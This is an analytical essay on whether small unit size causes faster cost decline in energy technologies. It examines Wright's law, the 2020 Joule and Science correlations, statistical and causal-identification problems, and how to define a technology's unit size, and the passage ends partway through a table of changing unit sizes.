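# Does small unit size cause faster cost decline? Measurement and causal identification problems

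## Learning rates, unit size and what the claim says

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as the world makes more of them, but at very different speeds. Solar modules sold for about $82 per watt in 1976 and $0.26 in 2019, according to the price series in Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2021), *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies*. The price of onshore wind turbines fell much less, from $5.18 per watt in 1983 to $1.47 in 2019. Dams have hardly become cheaper, and in some cost histories nuclear power becomes more expensive. People who compare these histories have noticed that the technologies with fast declines tend to come in small units that factories make by the million, while those with slow declines come as a few very large plants. Small unit size may cause the faster decline, but this is much harder to establish than the pattern itself.

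### Wright's law and the learning rate

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour hours needed for the next airframe fell in a regular way as the number already built rose. Under Wright's law, which generalises this finding, cost falls as a power of cumulative production.

C(x) = C₁ x^(−b)

Here x is the total produced so far, C(x) is the cost of making one more unit, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b.

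Doubling cumulative production x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of x. Each doubling therefore cuts cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. If b = 0.322, for instance, 2^(−b) is 0.80, so each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost and the learning rate is 20%. Older papers often quote the fraction that remains, the "progress ratio", and call this an 80% curve. Each successive doubling requires more additional production, from one megawatt to go from one to two, to half a million megawatts to go from half a million to a million.

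Modest differences in learning rate compound into large differences in cost. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, consider a technology that grows from 1 megawatt of cumulative capacity to 1 terawatt. This millionfold expansion, which they call common for successful energy technologies, takes about 20 doublings. At a learning rate of 4%, each doubling leaves 96% of the cost, and 20 doublings leave about 44%. At 20%, they leave a little over 1%. If two technologies with these rates started at the same cost, an added megawatt of the slower one would now cost 38 times as much. The total cost of the first terawatt would differ less, about 25-fold, because the early megawatts cost much the same in both cases. Even learning rates of 11% and 17% would lead to a fourfold difference in the cost of an added megawatt.

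Estimates of a learning rate are quite sensitive to the period and data used. For solar modules, Glenk and colleagues get about 21% from the years 1976 to 2008 and about 39% from 2008 to 2019. That gap, for a single product, is wider than the gap between the 4% and 20% in the example. Part of the problem is that the data are prices, which can differ from costs. For most of 2008 to 2013, manufacturers sold modules below their long-run cost of production, after Chinese firms had greatly expanded capacity. The choice of currency alone can change the estimate by up to 16 percentage points, according to work that Glenk and colleagues cite. Any comparison across dozens of technologies is subject to the same noise, which may not average out.

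### Granular and lumpy technologies

The usual terms for the two ends of the size scale, granular and lumpy, come from Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*. Granular technologies have small units with a low price per item, and they grow by replication, as buyers add capacity by buying more units. Lumpy technologies have large, expensive, indivisible units, and their makers tend to add capacity by building each one bigger. Solar panels, e-bikes and smart thermostats sit towards the granular end, and light rail and plants for capturing carbon dioxide sit towards the lumpy end. Wilson and colleagues stress that this is a continuum, and the size axis on their chart of learning rates runs from about a thousandth of a watt to about a gigawatt (a billion watts). In electricity generation alone, *Nuclear power versus renewables* puts nuclear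 units three orders of magnitude larger than wind units, and wind units three orders larger than solar units. Whether one unit of solar power is the panel or the whole solar farm is itself disputed.

A bigger boiler or turbine usually costs less per megawatt than a small one (a unit scale economy), while a bigger factory usually makes each small item for less (a manufacturing scale economy). Both can occur while experience accumulates, and a plain learning curve doesn't separate their effects from the effect of learning.

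Having more units does not by itself give a technology a higher learning rate. If unit size stays fixed, doubling the megawatts doubles the number of units, whether they are panels or reactors. Small size does increase the number of doublings needed to reach a given capacity. A terawatt is a thousand one-gigawatt reactors, about ten doublings from the first, or a billion one-kilowatt solar systems, about thirty doublings from the first. With equal learning rates, the cost of a solar system would therefore have fallen further from that of the first unit. The claim about unit size is stronger, because it means that each doubling also reduces cost by a larger percentage when units are small.

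### Where the idea came from

Researchers suspected that size matters before they measured its effect systematically. In the 1960s the economist Edwin Mansfield found that industrial processes requiring a smaller investment spread faster, a result that Wilson and colleagues count among the forerunners of their work. Christiansson's *Diffusion and Learning Curves of Renewable Energy Technologies* (1995) sorted progress ratios into groups for big plants, modules and continuous operation.

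*Small Is Profitable* (2002), by Amory Lovins, Datta and colleagues, made the fullest early argument. Lovins was head of research at the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy think tank. The book lists 207 benefits of small, distributed power sources. Most concern finance, reliability and the grid, and only a few concern learning. Makers of a small device can go through many product generations in the time it takes to build one giant plant. They can apply each lesson at once, while the builder of a giant plant may wait a decade or two for the next plant. Small devices also move work from the building site, where productivity grows slowly, into the factory. These are good reasons to expect a higher learning rate, but they are not measurements of one.

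Lovins also directly attacked the case for large plants in a March 2002 lecture previewing *Small Is Profitable*. He claimed that the savings from building larger steam plants in the United States had vanished and then reversed, and that above a few hundred megawatts they had probably been illusory all along. This goes rather far, since research that Wilson and colleagues cite attributes almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970 to larger plants. The two accounts are compatible if the gains were real for decades and then ran out, which is roughly how Lovins describes the history elsewhere in the lecture. *Does a Big Economy Need Big Power Plants?* (Lovins, 2009) used the modern terms, contrasting "lumpy" plants with "granular" projects, and compared giant power stations with the mainframe computers of the 1960s.

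Jessika Trancik, now at MIT, brought the question closer to innovation research in *Scale and innovation in the energy sector* (2006). She compared photovoltaics with nuclear fission and argued that a limited public budget can speed up innovation more effectively in small-scale technologies than in those that can only be built as large power plants. Her later conference abstract, *Determinants of the rate of improvement in energy technologies*, treats unit size as one candidate explanation alongside economies of scale and design complexity, which seems the right way to treat it.

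Estimating a learning rate takes cost data over at least several doublings of cumulative output. A new technology has no such data, so its learning rate is unknown when investors and governments most want to know it. Its unit size, however, is known from the design. If unit size helps predict the learning rate, forecasters could use it to guess how the technology's cost will change.

### Three claims in one sentence

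"Small technologies get cheaper faster" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The claim can mean that unit size predicts the learning rate, so that knowing how big a technology's units are helps in estimating its rate. Size need not cause the rate for this to be true, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. Supporting this version of the claim takes a sample of technologies that resembles the ones to be forecast, and a test on cases not used to fit the trend. Sweerts and colleagues (2020) and Wilson and colleagues (2020) both found such a correlation, with a lot of scatter.

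The claim can also mean that making the same technology smaller would raise its learning rate. The case for small modular reactors, which are nuclear plants shrunk so that factories can build much of each one, depends on this version. Comparing solar panels with reactors does little to support it, because they differ in physics, buyers, regulation and much else besides size. Testing it requires cases where size changes while other factors stay constant or nearly constant.

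A higher learning rate would not be enough reason for an engineer to choose a smaller unit, because shrinking the unit loses economies of unit scale. Suppose a small version initially costs 50% more per megawatt than a large one but has a learning rate of 15%, compared with 10% for the large one. If both start from the same cumulative capacity and grow equally fast, the small version needs about seven doublings to match the large one's cost, which means cumulative capacity has to grow more than a hundredfold.

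The 2020 papers use both meanings. Sweerts and colleagues suggest that developers may need to consider unit size in the design phase, which treats unit size as a cause, though they add that several comparison problems must be resolved before anyone can draw reliable conclusions. Wilson and colleagues want governments to include granularity among their criteria for funding research. A good predictor may be enough for a funder choosing between two finished designs, but an engineer thinking of dividing a design into smaller units needs the causal claim to be true.

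The last meaning is that producing more lowers cost. This is Wright's law read as a causal statement, and it justifies subsidies meant to lower a technology's cost by increasing its production. It is logically separate from the other two meanings. Production might lower costs at the same rate for dams and for batteries, in which case unit size would be irrelevant. Or unit size might predict how fast costs fall while something other than production causes the decline.

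The main alternative to cumulative production as an explanation for falling costs is the passage of time. In Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, progress depends on time and not on output. Steady growth in production makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes C = C₁ e^(−bgt), and cost falls at a constant rate per year, as it would if only time mattered. Trancik and her collaborators checked six such laws against data for 62 technologies and found exponential growth in production across a wide range of them, as the Santa Fe Institute reported. Glenk and colleagues fit their curves within Wright's framework and say they do not try to validate it against alternatives.

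### Confounders, mediators, survivors and reverse causation

A confounder is a third factor that affects both things being compared. Schoolchildren with larger feet read better because older children have larger feet and have had more lessons. Sector could confound the relationship between unit size and learning rate in the same way. Household appliances are small because kitchens are small, and they also sell to millions of buyers in competitive markets. If competition drives their cost down, appliances will combine small units with high learning rates even if unit size has no effect.

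A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect. For example, cycling to work improves fitness, which lowers the resting pulse. An analyst who compares only cyclists and non-cyclists of equal fitness will find little or no benefit, because the comparison removes the step through which cycling works. Estimating the total effect of unit size therefore requires adjusting for confounders but not for mediators.

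That advice is hard to follow when the same variable could be a mediator or a confounder. According to Solar Daily, researchers at MIT and elsewhere found that more complex technologies improve more slowly, where complexity depends on how a technology's components are interconnected. If shrinking a product also makes it simpler, design complexity is a mediator. But if some machines have to be both large and complex because of the job they do, complexity is a confounder, and leaving it out will overstate the benefit of small size. We cannot tell from a regression which is the case.

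Tables of learning rates are subject to survivorship bias, because they include a technology only if enough of it sold, for long enough, to trace a curve. This bias may be stronger for small technologies. Wilson and colleagues note that nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation (equipment that removes sulphur from power-station exhaust) spread despite negative learning rates, because policy and institutions supported them. A small device whose cost did not fall would more likely have disappeared without leaving a data series. If so, the tables include large-unit technologies that failed to get cheaper but few small-unit ones, and they overstate the advantage of small size.

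Under reverse causation, falling cost leads to higher output or smaller units. Cheaper solar panels sell in larger numbers, so a chart of cost against output would slope downwards even if output had no effect on cost. Similarly, once a product is cheap enough for households, its makers have a reason to offer it in household sizes, and the small units are then a result of the falling cost.

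## Comparisons across energy technologies

The evidence that small technologies have higher learning rates comes mainly from two short articles published in April 2020, one by Wilson and colleagues in *Science* and the other a commentary by Sweerts and colleagues in *Joule*. Both teams plotted the learning rates of existing energy technologies against the logarithm of unit size and fitted a straight line. Neither compared small and large versions of the same product, so they found a correlation across technologies as different as air conditioners and dams.

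### A line through 41 technologies

Sweerts and colleagues did not estimate any learning curves of their own. They collected rates from the peer-reviewed literature for 41 technologies and estimated a typical unit size for each. For a coal-fired station with several generating units, they used the capacity of one unit and not of the whole station. The average learning rate was 20% for the 18 technologies that use energy, such as household appliances and vehicles. It was 14% for the 11 that store or convert energy, such as batteries and electrolysers (devices that make hydrogen with electricity), and 10% for the 12 that supply it. Their fitted line is approximately

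learning rate (%) = 14 − 0.68 × ln(unit size in MW)

The fitted line gives a learning rate, in percent, of about 14 − 0.68 ln(S), where S is unit size in megawatts. The coefficient of 0.68 is the published value, and the 14 is calculated from two points on the line, 17% at 10 kilowatts and 11% at 100 megawatts. A tenfold increase in size lowers the learning rate by about 1.6 percentage points (the published figure is 1.5). The rate falls from about 19% for a one-kilowatt device to about 9% for a one-gigawatt plant.

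The article gives an R² of 0.22 for this line but no margin of error for its slope. The margin can be calculated from R² and the number of technologies, which is 41. The slope is √(0.22 × 39 / 0.78), or about 3.3, times its standard error. The standard error is therefore about 0.47 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points per tenfold change in size. Between a kilowatt and a gigawatt, this interval implies a difference in learning rate of about 4 to 15 points.

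This calculation treats the 41 technologies as independent, but they include several types of battery and fuel cell, which share materials, manufacturers and customers. If the 41 provided only as much information as 25 unrelated technologies, the interval would widen to about 0.3 to 2.8. That interval still excludes zero, so chance alone seems an unlikely explanation for the correlation.

The fitted line accounts for 22% of the variance in learning rates across these technologies (R² = 0.22), which does not mean that small size produces 22% of the fall in cost. Because variance is a squared quantity, the improvement is smaller when measured in percentage points. Judging by the confidence interval that Sweerts and colleagues give for the average rate, the standard deviation of the 41 rates is about 9.5 points, compared with about 8.4 points around the fitted line. Knowing a technology's unit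 size therefore reduces the typical error in predicting its learning rate by only about 12%. Central air conditioners, with a learning rate of 39%, are some 20 points above the line, while pumped hydroelectric storage, at −2%, is about 11 points below it, assuming a one-gigawatt unit.

*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) cites an older survey of 108 data sets from 22 industrial sectors, in which learning rates averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Learning rates for energy technologies thus vary about as much after adjusting for unit size as the rates in that survey did without the adjustment.

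### How the rates went into the fit

Some of this scatter is probably measurement error. When a technology had several published rates, Sweerts and colleagues used either the mean or the rate that covered the longest period. These two rules can give quite different results. Samadi (2018), in *The experience curve theory and its application in the field of electricity*, reviewed 67 studies of power-generating technologies. For onshore wind, the older studies based on worldwide capacity typically found learning rates of 10% to 19%, while three with more recent data found only 2% to 8%. The midpoints of those ranges differ by about as much as the fitted line predicts for a millionfold change in unit size.

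To keep the analysis simple, Sweerts and colleagues also plotted only the mean rate for each technology and left its confidence interval out of the fit. Random error in the rates does not bias the slope on average, although it does lower R². Unequal error is more of a problem, because an unweighted fit lets a poorly measured rate influence the line as much as a well-measured one. Two learning curves plotted by Samadi show how much the quality of the fit can differ. Cumulative capacity accounts for 93% of the variance in world solar module prices from 1975 to 2015 (both on logarithmic scales), but for only 33% of the variance in the cost of American wind projects from 1983 to 2015. An unweighted comparison treats the resulting learning rates, 22% for solar and 6% for wind, as equally reliable.

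The *Joule* article is also slightly inconsistent. Its text gives hydroelectric generation a learning rate of 1%, but its summary table gives 3% as the lowest rate for any supply technology, a category that surely includes hydropower. The discrepancy hardly matters for the main result, since moving one of 41 points by two percentage points changes the slope by a few hundredths of a point. Readers can check which value went into the fit in the data file published with the article.

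Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between a technology's total installed capacity and its learning rate. This counts somewhat against the possibility that the link between small unit size and faster learning merely reflects how widely each technology has spread.

### The *Science* article

Wilson and colleagues relate granularity to nine measures, two of which are learning rates. The others include the speed of adoption, technical lifetime and job creation. For conventional learning rates, which are based on cumulative capacity, unit size gives an R² of 0.33 with a p-value of 0.00072. For de-scaled rates, which count experience in units built and remove the effect of bigger units on cost, R² is also 0.33 but the p-value is 0.025.

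The same R² can yield such different p-values only if the samples differ in size. The p-values imply about 31 technologies for the conventional rates and about 15 for the de-scaled ones. The charts' size axes also start at different points, a thousandth of a watt for conventional rates and 100 watts for de-scaled rates, so the second comparison omits the smallest devices.

The matching R² values do not prove that the relationship survives de-scaling intact. With 15 technologies, a 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.01 to 0.7. De-scaling could have removed most of the relationship or made it stronger, and this sample is too small to tell which. The data also do not establish that the relationship is tighter in *Science* than in *Joule*, because the interval around the *Joule* R² of 0.22 is about 0.04 to 0.46, which includes the *Science* value of 0.33. The *Science* charts show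 no slopes, so readers cannot compare points of learning per tenfold change in size, which would be more useful than comparing R².

Both comparisons include nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation, the two technologies with strongly negative learning rates. Both are large, and in a sample of about 15, two low points towards the large end of the size axis can account for much of the slope. The article reports no fit without them.

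Learning is also among the weaker relationships in the article. The R² with unit cost is 0.80 for technical lifetime and 0.77 for the number of component parts. Wilson and colleagues use unit cost and unit size interchangeably as measures of granularity because the two are so closely correlated. Among the relationships they report as statistically significant, only the time a technology takes to spread through its market has a lower R² (0.22) than learning.

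Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that each of these charts relates two variables and omits many others, and they attribute the weaker fits partly to the diversity of technologies and markets in their samples. They describe the benefits of granularity as "neither deterministic nor realisable in all contexts". They note that some large technologies have no small substitute, such as those used for long-haul flights and for making steel and cement. They also accept that the fast cost decline of small technologies comes partly from economies of scale in large production runs, and not only from learning.

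### Two samples from one literature

The agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent. Only a limited number of energy technologies have cost histories long enough to yield a learning rate, so samples of 41 and about 31 are bound to share many of them. A true replication would need technologies that neither team used, perhaps from outside the energy sector.

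The underlying studies probably overlap as well. Sweerts and colleagues cite a collection of learning rates by Alan McDonald and Leo Schrattenholzer of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. All six researchers who wrote the *Science* article were affiliated with the same institute. A companion paper, *Learning curves and technology assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002), presented 42 energy-related rates, some that the pair calculated and some from earlier literature. When researchers build collections out of older ones, a single estimate from decades ago can end up in several data sets that look separate.

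Even so, the two teams sometimes assigned different learning rates to the same technology. Nuclear power has a strongly negative rate in the *Science* charts. Its rate in the *Joule* data must be positive, because nuclear plants are in the supply category, where no technology has a rate below 1%. If Sweerts and colleagues had used −17%, an estimate for France that Samadi reports, their slope would have been about a quarter of a point steeper per tenfold change in size, so their choice worked against the hypothesis, if anything. It is still uncomfortable that two studies often cited for the same conclusion disagree about whether nuclear power became cheaper or more expensive with experience.

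The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has brought the *Joule* data to a much wider readership. Its *Sixth Assessment Report Working Group III*, the volume on reducing emissions, charts the same 41 learning rates in two chapters. The chart in the chapter on energy demand again plots the rates against the logarithm of unit size. In the caption, the IPCC states that learning from small-scale granular technologies "outperforms learning from larger supply-side technologies". This wording combines two contrasts, small against large and demand against supply, that the data do not cleanly separate. The charts add no new observations, so treating them as further support for the claim counts the *Joule* data twice.

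The summary of the demand chapter, *Demand, services and social aspects of mitigation* (Creutzig, Roy and colleagues, 2021), goes further and states with "high confidence" that granular technologies are associated with faster learning. The same sentence also covers faster adoption, greater efficiency, less lock-in and more employment, so the rating applies to several claims whose evidence differs in strength. The sentence is defensible as a statement about association, though "high" seems slightly too confident for the learning part. The abstract of the *Science* article, by contrast, mentions only "potential advantages". Arnulf Grubler, who co-wrote that article, was a lead author of the chapter, and his co-authors Charlie Wilson and Caroline Zimm contributed to it. This overlap is unsurprising because the IPCC recruits specialists, but it means the chapter is not an outside check on their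 work.

Some later publications apply the 2020 result without retesting it. *Building back better* (Wilson, De Stercke and Zimm, 2023) used granularity to assess how governments spent their pandemic recovery funds. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023), a November 2023 talk, presented the original *Science* charts under the heading that more granular technologies "improve quicker".

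### Whether the rates are comparable

Sweerts and colleagues list four reasons for caution. First, researchers calculate learning rates with different methods and assumptions. Second, it may be wrong to pool technologies from different categories, since separate fits for demand, storage and supply do not reproduce the overall line. Third, the causes of a fall in cost are often unclear. Fourth, technologies at different stages of maturity differ in how much they can still improve. Differences in method would only add scatter if they were random, but they could create a false relationship between unit size and learning rate if researchers tended to use one method for small technologies and another for large ones.

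Samadi reviewed the literature and found that learning rates were generally much higher for small-scale generating technologies, especially solar power and onshore wind, than for larger ones such as nuclear power and offshore wind. This agrees with both 2020 articles, but the evidence is very uneven.

| Technology | Studies | Learning rates | Main findings in Samadi's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 30 | 73 | Worldwide: 10% to 19% in older studies, 2% to 8% in three newer ones |
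| Solar photovoltaics | 28 | 63 | Mostly 15% to 25% for modules |
| Solar thermal | 5 | 6 | 10% and 11% worldwide, 16% in Spain |
| Biomass | 3 | 7 | 2% to 15% for the cost of electricity |
| Coal | 3 | 6 | 6% to 12% |
| Nuclear | 3 | 3 | 22%, −17% and −49% |
| Offshore wind | 2 | 6 | 0% to 3% |
| Natural gas | 2 | 5 | −13% to 25% |

Onshore wind and solar power account for 136 of the 169 learning rates, or four fifths. Nuclear, coal and gas, which have the largest units, together account for 14. The large-unit end of any line fitted to these data therefore depends on a few old estimates, several of them from one country.

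Estimates of nuclear power's learning rate vary too widely to give a single reliable figure. One American study found 22% for plants built between 1960 and 1973, and another found −49% for plants completed between 1971 and 1978. Samadi doubts that learning curves are useful for nuclear power at all. Other studies he cites found learning rates of 10% to 12% for reactors of the same type designed and built by the same firm. Gigawatt-scale units can evidently get cheaper with repetition, at least under those conditions. The industry-wide rate also reflects tighter regulation, design changes and rising wages.

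Offshore wind fits the size explanation badly. An offshore turbine is a few megawatts and a coal unit is often several hundred, yet learning rates are lower for offshore wind than for coal. Offshore turbines are also similar to onshore ones, for which most studies found much faster learning. Samadi points to high commodity prices and a turbine shortage when the early offshore farms were built, neither of which has much to do with turbine size. One of the two offshore studies found a learning rate of 0%, or 3% after correcting for copper and steel prices.

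Researchers also tend to measure experience differently for different technologies. In the studies that Samadi collected, 44 of the 63 learning rates for solar use worldwide capacity, compared with 17 of the 73 for onshore wind. Most of the wind rates use the capacity of one or more European countries. This choice can greatly change the estimated learning rate. Suppose that turbine prices halve while world capacity doubles five times, and that the capacity of a country that started late doubles ten times over the same years. The learning rate is 13% measured against world capacity and 7% measured against the country's own. If analysts use world capacity more often for small, widely traded products, some of the apparent advantage of small units will come from this difference in measurement.

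Studies also differ in which costs they count. Most solar studies use the factory price of the module, while learning curves for nuclear plants normally include on-site construction. A solar installation also needs mounting, wiring and labour, and reviewers disagree about how fast these have become cheaper. Samadi saw signs that their cost had fallen at least as much as that of the modules. Ouassou and colleagues, drawing on later studies, report worldwide learning rates of 11% and 15% for these other costs, compared with an average of 23% for modules in an earlier review. If the lower figures are right, a complete solar installation has a lower learning rate than its modules, and the gap between solar and large plants narrows.

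Ouassou and colleagues reviewed learning rates for energy modelling but did not test the effect of unit size. They conclude that the uncertainty in a learning rate can often be as large as the rate itself, even for technologies with many published studies. Later estimates for solar modules range from about 8% to about 40%. For offshore turbines, they note that an earlier review reported 5% to 19%, compared with 0% to 3% in Samadi's review. Such differences between reviews of one technology are as large as the differences between technologies that the 2020 articles try to explain.

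In a news item from the University of Amsterdam, Remko Detz, who co-wrote the *Joule* paper, suggested that manufacturers could combine many relatively small electrolysers instead of designing units of several megawatts. If the correlation between unit size and learning rate were fully causal, shrinking a unit from 5 megawatts to 5 kilowatts would raise the learning rate by about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8. The news item calls unit size "inversely proportional" to cost reduction, which is far too strong. Halving the size would then double the cost reduction, whereas on the fitted line it adds half a point to the learning rate. One estimate of the learning rate for electrolysis that Ouassou and colleagues cite is 18%, plus or minus 13 points, so the predicted gain from smaller units is well within the uncertainty about how fast electrolysers get cheaper.

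## Deciding what counts as one unit

The estimate for electrolysers treats an electrolyser as having a definite size, but an electrolyser is a stack of cells, and a hydrogen plant may contain many stacks. In *Building back better*, Wilson and colleagues price one electrolyser at anything from about £10,000 to about £10 million, and they acknowledge that their approach is sensitive to the definition of a unit. Anyone who plots learning rate against unit size has to decide, for every technology, whether the unit is a part, a product or an installation, and these can differ in size by a factor of a million.

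### Four possible units

The unit could be the smallest part a factory replicates, the item a manufacturer sells, the item an installer connects, or everything an investor approves in one decision. The sizes in this table are approximate.

| Technology | Smallest replicated part | Item sold | Item installed | Investment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Cell, 5 W | Module, 300 W | Rooftop system, 5 kW | Park, 100 MW |
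| Wind | Blade, a third of a turbine | Turbine, 4 MW | Turbine, 4 MW | Farm, 200 MW |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Cell, 30 W | Car battery pack, 100 kW | Storage container, 1 MW | Storage site, 100 MW |
| Nuclear | Fuel pellet, under 100 W | Reactor, 1 GW | Reactor, 1 GW | Station, 2 to 6 GW |

A reactor is about three million times the size of a solar module if the unit is the item sold, but a nuclear station is only 20 to 60 times the size of a solar park if the unit is the investment decision. A large reactor also holds more than ten million uranium pellets, so each pellet accounts for less electricity than a solar module. The large gap between solar and nuclear power appears only in the middle columns of the table.

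There are good reasons to use those columns, since manufacturers quote prices for modules and reactors, and a pellet does nothing useful by itself. *Building back better* defines the unit as the "lowest functional specification" of a technology, excluding the infrastructure it needs. That definition rules out the pellet. The solar cell is debatable because it generates electricity, but at only about half a volt.

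Wilson (2009), in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies*, had instead usually defined a unit as the highest level at which a technology operates as a whole, before market and institutional factors come in. He calls this choice subjective and admits that it suits the available data, which are much easier to find for whole units and plants than for components. The two definitions give similar answers largely because Wilson makes an exception for modular technologies, where he takes the smaller module as the unit, such as one steam turbine in a coal-fired plant that may have several.

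For coal-fired stations, Sweerts and colleagues counted each "individual generation chain or entity" as one unit, not the whole facility. This rule has much the same effect, and it also splits a solar park into its panels. But a panel needs an inverter before it can feed the grid, and one inverter often serves many panels, so a chain could equally well include a hundred panels.

Splitting modular technologies into modules also makes the argument slightly circular, because the analyst has used modularity to decide unit size. If the costs of modular technologies fall faster for a reason other than unit size, the chart will still show faster cost decline at smaller sizes.

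### Moving solar power along the axis

Suppose an analyst first enters solar power as a 300-watt module and then reclassifies it as a 100-megawatt park, which is about 330,000 times larger, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. On the line fitted to the *Joule* data, the predicted learning rate drops from about 19.5% to about 11%, although nothing about solar power has changed. Sweerts and colleagues use a rate of 23% for solar panels. That is 3 or 4 points above the line for a module, so solar looks like a fairly typical small technology, but 12 points above the line for a park, which makes it look like an exception.

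The fitted line would move much less. If solar entered the fit at 300 watts, the published summary statistics imply that moving it to 100 megawatts would reduce the slope from about 1.6 to about 1.4 points per tenfold change in size, and R² from 0.22 to about 0.18. A correlation across 41 technologies can persist after one such change. Consistently counting facilities instead of items as units would weaken it more, because that would make wind units about 50 times larger and nuclear units only a few times larger. Most of the difference in size among power sources would disappear, while the differences in learning rate would remain.

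Cost and size should be measured for the same unit, so a module's learning rate shouldn't be paired with a solar park's size. *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements* (Healey, 2015) includes data on solar power at two levels. Modules grew from 31 to 127 watts and had a learning rate of 23%, while installed systems grew from 4 to 20 kilowatts and had a rate of 18%. These rates seem to agree with the *Joule* line, which predicts a gap of about 3 percentage points between units of those sizes, but the two series differ in more than unit size. The module series covers the world from 1975 to 2001, the system series covers the United States from 1998 to 2011, and system costs include much besides the modules.

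It is easy to lose track of the level even within one data set. Healey's module series ends with a cumulative 1,373 megawatts across 1.09 billion units, or 1.3 watts each. That is about right for a single cell of the period but a hundred times too small for his 127-watt module. The discrepancy hardly affects his learning rate, because multiplying every count by 100 leaves the number of doublings unchanged. In a regression on unit size, however, a hundredfold error would shift the predicted learning rate by about 3 points.

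### Fridges, cars and airliners in megawatts

A rule about generation chains does not cover devices that use energy, the largest group in the *Joule* sample. In his 2009 study, Wilson converted the horsepower of cars and the thrust of jet engines into megawatts, reasoning that engine capacity reflects how much mobility a vehicle can provide. For mobile phones he recorded only the number of subscribers, because he did not consider their capacity in megawatts meaningful.

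Even when a product has a power rating on its label, its size can be measured in more than one way. An air conditioner that draws one kilowatt of electricity may remove three kilowatts of heat. A car with a 100-kilowatt engine needs perhaps a fifth of that at a steady speed. An LED bulb draws about 9 watts and the incandescent bulb it replaces drew 60, so measured by power it is nearly seven times smaller, though it gives the same light. These choices matter less than the choice between a module and a park, because a fivefold difference in size changes the predicted learning rate by only about one percentage point.

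Megawatts are a poor guide to how a thing is made. A 100-kilowatt car is larger, on this scale, than the average wind turbine installed in Denmark in 1981 (about 40 kilowatts). Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, puts the engine capacity of the largest airliners at around 300 megawatts. That makes an airliner comparable in size to a coal-fired generating unit, although manufacturers assemble airliners one after another in a factory. Battery makers usually quote cost per kilowatt-hour stored, which doesn't determine a battery's size in megawatts. The same 60-kilowatt-hour pack can deliver 30 kilowatts for two hours or 120 kilowatts for half an hour, depending on how its owner uses it.

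### Size, price and number produced

Wilson and colleagues rely on the correlation between unit size and unit cost when they substitute one for the other. This correlation is very strong. When they fit energy supply and energy end-use technologies separately, R² is 0.84 in one group and 0.97 in the other.

Much of this correlation is arithmetic. The cost of a unit is its size multiplied by its cost per megawatt, so on logarithmic scales

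log(unit cost) = log(unit size) + log(cost per megawatt)

Unit size varies over many orders of magnitude, while cost per megawatt varies far less. Suppose the standard deviation, in powers of ten, is 2.5 for size and 0.5 for cost per megawatt, and that the two are unrelated. Regressing log cost per unit on log size then gives an R² of 2.5² / (2.5² + 0.5²), or 0.96. Even if the standard deviation of cost per megawatt were 1, so that it was commonly ten times above or below average, R² would still be 0.86. A high R² is therefore compatible with large price differences between units of the same size, and is not evidence that size and price affect learning in the same way.

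Price has the practical advantage of covering technologies with no natural capacity, such as insulation, but it is no easier to define than capacity. *Building back better* prices solar panels at £1,000 to £10,000 a unit, which is the cost of a rooftop system and far more than the cost of a single panel. Elsewhere it gives the size of a panel as 0.001 megawatts, which is the capacity of about three ordinary modules.

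Price would also be a misleading predictor of learning rates, because learning lowers it. After 20 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%, an item of fixed size costs about a hundredth of what it did at first. An analyst who used its current price would place it two orders of magnitude closer to the granular end of the scale because its cost had fallen quickly, and would then find that granular technologies have high learning rates. The two learning charts in the *Science* article avoid this problem by using unit size.

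Granularity, as that article defines it, also includes modularity and growth by replication. These properties often accompany small size and a low price, but not always. Wilson recounts that Boeing's plant in Seattle raised its output of B-17 bombers from 5 a month to 362 between 1941 and 1944. A B-17's four 1,200-horsepower engines produced about 3.6 megawatts in total, roughly as much as a modern wind turbine. The plane was large and expensive, but also standardised and made in great numbers. A deep retrofit of a house is small compared with any power station, but builders have to adapt it to each house, and *Building back better* counts whole-home retrofits as lumpy.

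Treating all these properties as one makes it impossible to tell which of them matters. A government could speed up learning by ordering many copies of one large reactor design if learning comes from repetition. Those orders would not change the learning rate if learning comes from small physical size, and engineers would need to shrink the reactor instead.

### Sizes that change over time

Even with an agreed definition, a technology has no single unit size, because new models differ in size from old ones. The table uses Healey's figures for the average unit size in each year. The last column shows how much the learning rate predicted by the *Joule* line changes when the final size is used instead of the initial one.

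| Technology | Period | Unit size | Change in predicted learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal units | 1913–2000 | 14.5 to 467 MW | −2.4 points |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 1981–2000 | 0.04 to 0.79 MW | −2.0 points |
| Wind turbines, United States | 1986–2011 | 0.15 to 1.79 MW | −1.7 points |
| Hydroelectric units | 1972–1997 | 116 to 126 MW | About 0 |
| Geothermal units, United States | 1981–2005 | 49.5 to 23.4 MW | +0.5 points |
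| Heat pumps, Switzerland | 1983–2008 | 18.8 to 9.3 kW | +0.5 points |

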